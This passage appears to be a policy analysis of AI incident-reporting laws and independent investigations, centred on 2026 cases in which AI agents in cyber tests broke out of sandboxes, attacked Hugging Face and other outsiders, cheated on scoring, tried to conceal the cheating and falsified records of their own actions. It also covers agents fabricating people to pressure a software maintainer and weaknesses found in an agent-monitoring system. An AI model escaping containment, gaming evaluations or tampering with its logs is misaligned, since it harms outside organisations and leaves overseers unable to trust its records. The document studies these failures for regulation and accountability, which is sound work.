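Arnold and Llerena thought the case for deception was arguable. The agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, but in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide this. OpenAI's August report strengthens that case, because the agents' written reasoning showed them trying to conceal their cheating. OpenAI could still argue that the agents escaped by exploiting a software flaw, which defeats a control without deceiving anyone.

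The condition about the setting is probably met, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not to make agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. OpenAI might reply that running a hacking test without safeguards encourages attempts to break out.

Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy, because stealing test answers is far from mass injury and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage somewhat. The argument that the incident met this requirement is stronger than they allow. The laws list three kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, and OpenAI's agents engaged in two of them by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But the attack was small, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether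 a small attack demonstrates a greater risk of a huge one. OpenAI would have had a respectable case for not reporting, though a weaker one after August than in July.

If the category did apply, the choice of deadline would have mattered. By 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of the package server. Under New York's rule, a report on that event would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents first compromised Hugging Face. Under California's, it would have been due on 20 July, the day the two companies made the link themselves.

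An earlier report would have helped only if somebody could have acted on it. The state laws require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short plain statement, and the reporting forms must also record whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. California would not have learned from such a report how the agents escaped or what they might do next.

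Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition assumes the wrong order of events. A report is supposed to prompt an investigation, and often only an investigation can establish whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous. Under these laws, the developer has to reach that conclusion before it reports, using evidence that only it holds.

### The Hugging Face case under the EU duty

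Article 73 would not have helped in July, because it did not yet apply and ExploitGym's agents were not a high-risk product. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) confirms that Article 55 imposes a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models. That duty already applied, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching it until 2 August 2026.

OpenAI's best defence is probably the Act's research exemption. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exempts tests of this kind. The exemption fits the research model well, because OpenAI never planned to release it. It would fit GPT-5.6 Sol less well if that model was already on sale in Europe when the test took place.

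Article 2 also states that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" to mean planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a sealed test. Unlike the exemption, the Code of Practice does not treat the period before release differently, since its reporting commitments apply throughout a model's life, as act legal notes, but a voluntary code cannot extend the reach of the law. The Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, so it evidently does not think the exemption settles the question.

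Even if the exemption doesn't apply, the Act requires a report only if the incident is serious. It lists four kinds of harm that qualify: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen credentials and a few days of rebuilding machines don't clearly fit any of these, though a leak of personal data could breach a law protecting fundamental rights.

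The Code is clearer, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model and specifically mentions cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the Code, and counting from 20 July, when it knew that its models were responsible, its report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI published a blog post on 21 July, but that does not replace a report to the AI Office. Reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one.

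A report under the Code would have been much more useful than one to California. According to act legal, the first report has seven items, including the victim, the model, the chain of events, the available evidence and the provider's recommendations to the authorities. The provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, with an analysis of the root cause and any related near misses. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents within two months, which shows why later reports should be compulsory. The Code also lets a provider group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. This avoids some disputes over whether one fault at ten hospitals counts as one incident or ten.

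### Who may see a report next

The state that receives a report may be the wrong body to act on it. California and Illinois may pass incident reports to the federal government, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, security or public safety. New York may pass them to any other government body, and has more discretion in how it weighs those risks. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests, which removes one of the drawbacks of sharing. None of the three states' laws provides for sending a report to other developers or to the victim.

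Large developers must also send the states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. New York may forward these summaries to other government bodies. The clauses on forwarding in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries, and both states allow access only to staff with a specific need to know.

This restriction could matter in a case like OpenAI's. If the intrusion was not a critical safety incident, a quarterly summary might be the only legally required document a state receives that mentions the agents' behaviour. California probably could not forward it to CAISI, which has the staff to interpret it. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits because most of the effort goes into producing the information, which does little good in a state office that lacks the expertise or authority to respond.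 They want governments to be able to share it with federal agencies and, where appropriate, with vulnerable companies and the public.

The public will learn little from these laws for some time. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The summaries will contain only anonymous, combined information, and may reveal little if few incidents meet the definition.

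Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it does not stop them from exchanging information with each other or issuing warnings. Its fifth paragraph allows confidential information to go to countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the US government should arrange such an agreement, since the EU's AI Office may soon know things about American models that American agencies do not.

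The paragraph refers to foreign "regulatory authorities". CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test models but do not regulate, so it is unclear whether either could receive a report directly. An agreement could name a regulator as the recipient and let it consult both bodies, but this would add a step in an emergency.

### One event, several reports

An AI incident can also trigger reporting duties under older laws on cybersecurity, personal data and finance. Suppose a European bank uses an AI agent to assess loan applications. The agent copies applicants' files to an outside storage service and disables the lending system for a day. It also disrupts the cloud company that hosts it and spreads to the bank's American subsidiary.

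| Law | Who reports | First report | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance | The bank | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | 72 hours after the first report, then a final report within about a month | Financial supervisor |
| GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | The bank | 72 hours | As facts emerge; also to the applicants if the risk to them is high | Data protection authority |
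| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors | The cloud company | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report within about a month | National CSIRT or cyber authority |
| CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure | The subsidiary | 72 hours, once the pending rule takes effect | When substantial new information emerges | CISA |

The AI Act could add two more reports. Assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the company that supplied the agent would report under Article 73 once that duty clearly applies. *Article 73* limits this report to breaches of fundamental rights if the supplier already has equivalent duties under other EU laws. The developer of the underlying model would report under Article 55. Five organisations might therefore send six reports about the same agent.

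These reports would also arrive in an unhelpful order. The bank's reports are due within days of the incident, when it may not know which model was involved or even that an AI agent caused it. The developer's report may come up to 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. None of the four older laws requires the bank or the cloud company to identify the AI model, and nothing automatically connects their reports with the developer's.

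Under NIS2, an organisation that reports an incident gets some help in return, and the AI laws should copy this. The organisation's 72-hour report has to include indicators of compromise where they are available, and the CSIRT should reply to the first warning with initial feedback, within 24 hours if possible. The state AI laws give developers no right to a reply.

The reporting rules of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, as Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* notes. They require makers of software and connected devices to report flaws in their products that a malicious actor is exploiting. If the rules had applied in July, JFrog would have had to decide whether OpenAI's agents were a malicious actor.

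In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company could submit information once for several authorities under laws including NIS2, GDPR and DORA. The same package would require reports to data protection authorities only when the risk to people is high, and extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. These changes were still under negotiation in late July 2026, according to White & Case.

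The proposal would let the bank make one submission instead of two, saving its staff time in the first days. But it leaves out the AI Act's incident reports and would not combine reports from different companies, so the authorities would still have to work out that the bank, the cloud company and the developer were describing the same event.

American reporting requirements are even more scattered. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a count of at least 45 federal cyber reporting requirements across 22 agencies, some of them duplicates. It also describes an American model for a single entry point, the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of events such as chemical spills and rail accidents and passes each to the right agency. People can report an event without knowing which agency handles it, which would have helped Hugging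 Face in July.

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From these, they identified seven choices that designers of an AI incident reporting system have to make. The last column applies their scheme to the American state laws.

| Dimension | Options | The three state laws |
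|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Mainly to keep the government informed, with penalties for failing to report |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, staff, users, victims, third parties, governments | Developers must and the public may; a state office receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, plus theft of weights that leads to injury |
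| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm; the deception category can include near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for frontier developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential: the state knows who reported |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing within government and anonymous annual summaries |

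A "hazard" is a dangerous feature of the system, such as an agent's ability to e-mail any file it can read. It becomes a "situation" when someone exposes the system to the outside world, for example by connecting the agent to real patient records. A near miss or a harm can then follow.

Wei and Heim found that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, which is why regulators usually run the compulsory systems and agencies without enforcement powers, such as NASA, run the voluntary ones. The AI laws mostly do not separate the two functions. In Illinois, companies report directly to the attorney general, who also sues for penalties. In the EU, the AI Office is part of the Commission, which can fine companies. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this may not be enough to reassure a company's lawyers.

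There is some evidence that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Car makers exploited vague rules on safety defects by denying that a fault was a defect or that it affected safety. An AI developer could exploit vague terms such as "deceptive techniques" in the same way.

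Voluntary systems do not always work either, even when they copy a successful design. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for American railways, modelled on its scheme for pilots. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join such a scheme, since they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details that investigators would need.

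Their comparison covers only American systems, does not weigh total costs against benefits, and leaves out cases in which an outsider attacks an AI system. Still, the nine industries provide better evidence than the AI laws, which are too new to have a record.

### How broad the trigger should be

The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad mandatory triggers bury serious signals under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing voluntarily. The first problem is a real danger in some settings. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If every business that uses AI agents had to report every near miss, an authority would probably spend most of its time on events like the hospital's blocked e-mail.

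The danger of too many reports is much smaller for frontier developers, because there are few of them and a precise trigger can limit the number of reports. A duty to report every transcript that Anthropic's filter selected would have produced millions of useless reports, whereas a duty to report every intrusion into an outside organisation's systems, harmful or not, would have produced four. The number depends far more on how the trigger is worded than on whether it requires harm.

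The second part has more support, because legal risk discourages sharing. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that firms expecting a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records, which would hinder both investigators and regulators. But compulsory accident reporting has not stopped pilots from using NASA's voluntary scheme. AI laws could likewise protect developers who voluntarily report near misses, while keeping the penalty for concealing an incident they had to report.

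Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden differently, by asking for less at first. A broad range of events would require only a simple notice, and fuller reports could wait until staff had contained the incident or officials asked for details. Less urgent findings could go into periodic reports, and some could be anonymous. Whether an event had to be reported would depend on how much the government could learn from it, so reportable events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security.

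Those categories are sensible aims but poor legal tests, since a company could argue for weeks about what was unexpected. Regulators would do better to define them as events that an engineer can recognise on the first day. Two events would cover most of the summer's cases: a model gains access to an outside organisation's systems without permission, or it takes control of equipment meant to contain or monitor it. The first would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion and all four of Anthropic's incidents. The second would have required a notice about OpenAI's package server in early July, without anyone having to decide whether the agents had been deceptive.

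Neither trigger would cover a model that gives dangerous medical advice or helps someone plan an attack, so a law would need other tests for those cases. A list of specific events also goes out of date as models gain new abilities. Arnold and Llerena therefore want regulators to have limited power to add new kinds of event to the list and drop those that have become well understood.

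## How technical bodies investigate an incident

An organisation that sends a notice on the first day can report that a model got into somebody else's systems, but can seldom explain how or why. Someone then has to examine the logs and the model to find out. Several kinds of technical body can do part of this work, but most need permission to begin.

| Body | What it can examine | By what right |
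|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | AI models, including unreleased ones | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | AI models, with some safeguards off, and the records of its own tests | Voluntary arrangements with developers |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models and their documentation, with outside experts if needed | Statute (the AI Act) |
| National CSIRTs | Logs and machines from an affected network | Usually the victim's request; in the EU, NIS2 makes such help one of their legal tasks |
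| CERT Coordination Center and AISIRT | Flaws in software and AI systems | A finder's report or a vendor's cooperation |
| Commercial forensic firms | Whatever the client hands over | Contract |
| Independent evaluators | A model's behaviour and written reasoning | Invitation, on negotiated terms |

The CERT Coordination Center belongs to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which in 2023 added AISIRT, a response team for security incidents involving AI. The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the bodies in the table, but because of the AI Act's research exemption, those powers may not cover a test of an unreleased model.

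The hospital in the earlier example could hire a forensic firm or ask its national CSIRT for help. Either could establish which files left the mail server and when, but not why the model chose the patient records. CAISI has the skills to investigate that and could do so if the developer agreed, but it is concerned with national security and would have little reason to spend time on one leaked file.

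The fullest public example of an outside investigation is the one OpenAI invited after the Hugging Face intrusion. It was carried out by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August. It found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 communicating agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Early accounts had said that the agents simply stole the answers. The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions.

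### Preserving the evidence

Investigators need the logs to reconstruct what happened and the model's weights to test how it behaves. Only the organisation running the system can save either in the first hours. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check in advance whether their records would let them reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts and approvals, and whatever it left behind.

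OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on 20 July. By then agents had administrator control of the machines it ran on, so they could have deleted or changed messages beforehand. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, because they saw agents try to delete messages and never saw one succeed, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset. At least 7% contained actions an agent had faked, so the record showed one command while the machine ran another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more convincing ones.

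Forensic specialists are used to intruders who wipe logs, but the difficulty here is unusual because the best evidence about the intruder is a record of its own work, which it was trying to alter. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security (METR, *Updates*). In practice, companies would write the logs to a system that the agents cannot reach.

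OpenAI preserved the weights of its research model but encrypted them and restricted access. This made sense as containment, but it prevented the outside investigators from using the model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

### Getting access

OpenAI and the investigators reached an agreement on 29 July, nine days after the two companies had connected their incidents. The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

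OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said it started with the day an agent first gained administrator access to the package server and ended with the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. This period left out the message boards that agents had been using since May and the agents' spread through OpenAI's own network up to 19 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. So although the alert of 27 June fell within the dates, the investigators' brief did not cover why staff let the test continue.

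The three had planned to spend two days on site and ended up spending six.

| Visit | Purpose | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | The original investigation | About 285, selected by OpenAI |
| 5–6 August | Find out how OpenAI had assembled the data; run more experiments | The same set |
| 15–16 August | Fill the gaps noted in the second draft | A further set of 1,196, making about 1,300 in all after overlaps |

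OpenAI had picked the first set by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can confirm what the company already knows but is unlikely to reveal anything else. The later set included every transcript that matched a simple search for the message board, and it considerably changed the investigators' understanding. Until the third visit, for example, they had thought that a recurring label on the board referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent that directed much of the work.

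The investigators took no payment, in line with METR's usual policy, but they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the analysis. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to request each set of data, which OpenAI supplied on several occasions.

An invited investigator can see a lot if the company cooperates, and OpenAI seems to have been unusually cooperative. But the investigators got the data they most needed only because OpenAI invited them back twice. If it had held them to the original two days, they would have published a report based on a fifth of the transcripts.

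### Reconstructing events

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Nobody could have read them all in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At first OpenAI's cyber safeguards hindered this work, as other providers' safeguards had hindered Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then gave the investigators a version of the model without these safeguards.

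The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them. They tested their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had transcripts of the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. After allowing for missing stretches, they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity itself.

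Using AI to do the reading is a more serious weakness, as Wijk and colleagues acknowledge. One analysis agent missed a lot of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used for the analysis. The investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose, though they noticed no case of it.

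Using a model from a different developer would have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts outside the company or bring a competitor's model in-house. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines might have been a reasonable compromise, at least for rechecking the most important findings.

Both companies hired commercial forensic firms, which are good at tracing an intruder through a network, while evaluators like METR are better at interpreting an agent's written reasoning. As far as is publicly known, no outside body has examined both companies' records together. A national CSIRT could do this if both companies asked it to, but would probably need an evaluator's help with the transcripts.

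### Reproducing the behaviour

A transcript records what a model did once. Investigators have to run the model again to learn whether it would do the same thing or stop if given more information. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

Because Anthropic was investigating its own models, it could restart them from chosen points in a transcript. In September it described doing this with Mythos 5, using one of the July transcripts and editing the evidence the model saw. In that incident the model had published a malicious software package while writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is the main reason Anthropic gave up its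 first explanation, that the model had attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. Rereading the transcript would not have settled the point, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic also built a simulation of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the 30% rate may not apply to the real internet.

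CAISI and AISI have the staff to run experiments like these, and AISI already tests models with safeguards removed. The developer would still have to give them the exact version involved in the incident, which it may never have released. Open-weight models are easier to test, because a forensic firm or a university could run one without asking the developer.

### Finding the cause

Finding the cause of a software flaw usually means finding the faulty code. AISIRT and the CERT Coordination Center could analyse the flaw in OpenAI's package server, for example. But agents went looking for such a flaw mostly because of the model's training, and only the developer has the training data.

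Wijk and colleagues could explain part of the agents' behaviour. The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. One OpenAI researcher also mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they helped so readily with the attack. That would be an important finding, but the investigators could not pursue it because their agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

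An investigation may end with only a hypothesis, even when the investigator has full access. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence and found no single cause. The tendency appeared in some training runs but did not grow during them. It had become rarer in newer models, possibly because of changes to their training.

On 28 July, the day before it signed the agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what a fuller investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Developers would log all incidents of agents acting against people's intentions and choose the worst for a deep investigation, which independent researchers would lead or at least review. The researchers would establish how the agents behaved and whether they would have done something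 worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

For a full investigation, researchers would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, the developer would also retrain a model without some of the data to see what changes. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests doing a narrower one first, like the August investigation, to give the public the basic facts.

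METR bases its case partly on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment, giving themselves extra privileges, inventing results or hiding what they had done. The count comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It is good evidence that July's incident had precedents at several companies, but it can't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. An invented test result is much less serious than a break-in, so few authorities would want to investigate all 44. Choosing the worst is sensible, though METR's proposal seems to leave that choice to the developers.

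### Publishing the findings

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

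METR has since published other work under different terms, and a comparison shows how much they vary.

| METR's work (2026) | What METR saw | What the company could remove | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, August | OpenAI's transcripts and messages; interviews | Any non-public information | Some verbatim reasoning and training details |
| Review of part of an Anthropic risk report, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Any part, or the whole review | Nothing |
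| How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, November | Extensive internal evidence | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had the strictest written terms, but nothing was removed from it. In November, Anthropic used a clause like OpenAI's to remove most of the best evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. The assessment lists what METR could and could not discuss. This is a real improvement on undisclosed cuts, but readers still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

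Anthropic has promised narrower restrictions on publication. On 15 October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access close to that of its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish on incidents without prior approval, and that Anthropic may redact only certain material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. The November study shows that even a company that grants this much access may redact heavily when the evidence is commercially valuable.

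METR's investigation of Anthropic's own four incidents will be the better test. Anthropic's agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information, both of which go beyond OpenAI's terms. METR does not appear to have published the results yet.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena, who had examined OpenAI's legal duty to report, as objecting that the only people known to have looked into the July incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They also say that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of taking steps to limit independent accountability and asked whether it had restricted the information available to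 METR and Redwood.

Wijk and colleagues had already answered much of that question in their report. They list what OpenAI withheld and what they could not check, and state that they did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and cannot vouch for it. They also admit that their relationship with OpenAI influenced some of their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions. METR needs good relations with developers, and the three knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They nevertheless stand by their conclusions.

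Both sides largely describe the same facts. The investigators had some independence, because OpenAI did not pay them, did not choose their conclusions and could not stop them from noting important redactions. But OpenAI decided whether there would be an investigation, which period it covered and what the investigators could ask, so they lacked the independence that matters for accountability. Their findings about the agents deserve a good deal of confidence, especially those that embarrass OpenAI. The report does not clear OpenAI's management of the incident, which was outside its scope.

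Money is probably a smaller problem for independent evaluators than access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it can't study unreleased models unless developers give it access, and a developer that disliked one report could refuse access for the next.

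METR and Redwood staff later covered part of what the August agreement had left out. They spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents, again by arrangement with the company, and found several new weaknesses. They published the results in October.

Unlike evaluators, Congress can compel evidence. IAPP reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI's part in the attack and sent the company 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. A committee can question executives about why a test continued, but it has few people who could interpret a thousand agent transcripts, so it would need technical help. METR's president has already testified to the Senate.

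### The UK institute's own incident

The UK institute came under investigation in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cyber security exercise on simulated networks. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

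| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, so most of this was a near miss in the terms used here. The runs were not independent, so the table may exaggerate how much worse Mythos 5 behaved than the other models. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single sustained effort.

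AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The first of the actions had taken place three days earlier, and AISI accepts that monitoring built for the test could have caught them sooner.

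AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's national authority for cyber incidents, and other authorities later that day, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. Before publishing on 4 August, a week after the discovery, it also told GitHub, which hosted the software project. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left there and notified the users the agent had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

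By 24 July, OpenAI had disclosed its incident, and Anthropic knew that Claude models, including Mythos 5, had attacked real systems. AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic warned AISI before that date, but a message to everyone then testing Mythos 5 could have prevented most of the 19 actions. AISI also admits that it did not revisit its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved.

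### Who investigates an investigator

AISI reviewed the runs itself, and both developers investigated their own models' part. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports OpenAI's explanation that its model had used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited. AISI lists among the causes that it had not specifically told the agent to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. Both accounts may be true if they refer to different prompts. But OpenAI attributes more of the problem to its own model than AISI does, which is surprising from the model's developer. An outside reviewer with access to all the prompts could check whether the accounts conflict.

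AISI intends to have METR carry out an independent review, and the two were still discussing its scope in August. METR has the right skills, but it discloses on its website that it is a partner of AISI. It also runs similar tests, so it has a stake in how strictly such tests are judged. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

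The NCSC is another candidate. It could judge the security failures well, but it might be reluctant to criticise AISI in public because both are part of government and, according to the UK government, work together on AI and national security. It would be better for METR to analyse the agents' behaviour and for a body outside AISI's department, reporting to Parliament, to examine the decisions to leave the internet open. Whoever investigates, AISI should agree in advance that it cannot redact criticism of itself, since it could hardly ask developers to accept outside scrutiny on terms it had refused.

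### What institutes can tell each other

Other governments' institutes run similar tests and could have used AISI's findings on 28 July. AISI owns some of what it learned, so it could have told every other institute straight away that open internet access had proved dangerous, and which settings it had used, without revealing anything confidential about a model. Telling them which model was responsible and how often it misbehaved is more delicate before the developer has had a chance to respond, but a warning restricted to institutes testing the same model would be justified when real people are at risk. Sharing full transcripts or details of unreleased models would usually require the developer's consent and a recipient able to keep them secure.

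The institutes formed an international network in November 2024 with ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Commission. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. Its work so far has focused on how to measure models, mostly through joint testing exercises and agreement on methods. It has no known role in responding to incidents, and no known duty officer or procedure for urgent warnings.

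The network could adopt a modest rule that any institute that stops a test because an agent has attacked outsiders tells the other members within a day. Turning the network into an emergency service would be a mistake, because CSIRTs already have contacts in other countries who answer at night. The members know each other and run comparable tests, so the message could be short. The rule would depend on good will, and CAISI might be slow to take part while it has no permanent leader.

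### Proposals for an investigation board

Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, has staff able to examine the AI systems involved, and can work with groups like METR. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that reviewed major cyber incidents from 2022, was partly similar. It could not compel anyone to cooperate, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

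Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members, subject to Senate confirmation, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. It would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses but have no regulatory powers, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The bill therefore follows the aviation model of separating investigation from punishment.

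The board would investigate major incidents on federal civilian systems and on other systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is neither a federal agency nor obviously critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether the July intrusion would qualify. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own package server would be even harder to include, except as a near miss. The board could subpoena transcripts and e-mails, but subpoenas work best for existing documents. To reproduce an agent's behaviour, the board would need the developer to unlock the model and provide the computers to run it, and the law should explicitly require this.

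A proposal from Senator Maria Cantwell would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This could help even without a board, because METR or CAISI would no longer have to wait for an invitation. The proposal would still leave open who decides that an incident deserves an investigation and who sets the questions, which were the weakest points of the August investigation.

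In mid-November, members of Congress from both parties put forward a bill to create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Until Congress passes such a bill, an American developer whose AI agents break into another company can still choose its own investigators or appoint none.

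## How flaws found by AI are disclosed to the organisations they affect

People investigating an AI incident may find a flaw in another organisation's product. In July 2026 OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw its agents had used in the package server. JFrog's other customers were presumably running the same software, and if OpenAI had published the details straight away, attackers could have used the flaw against them before JFrog had a fix.

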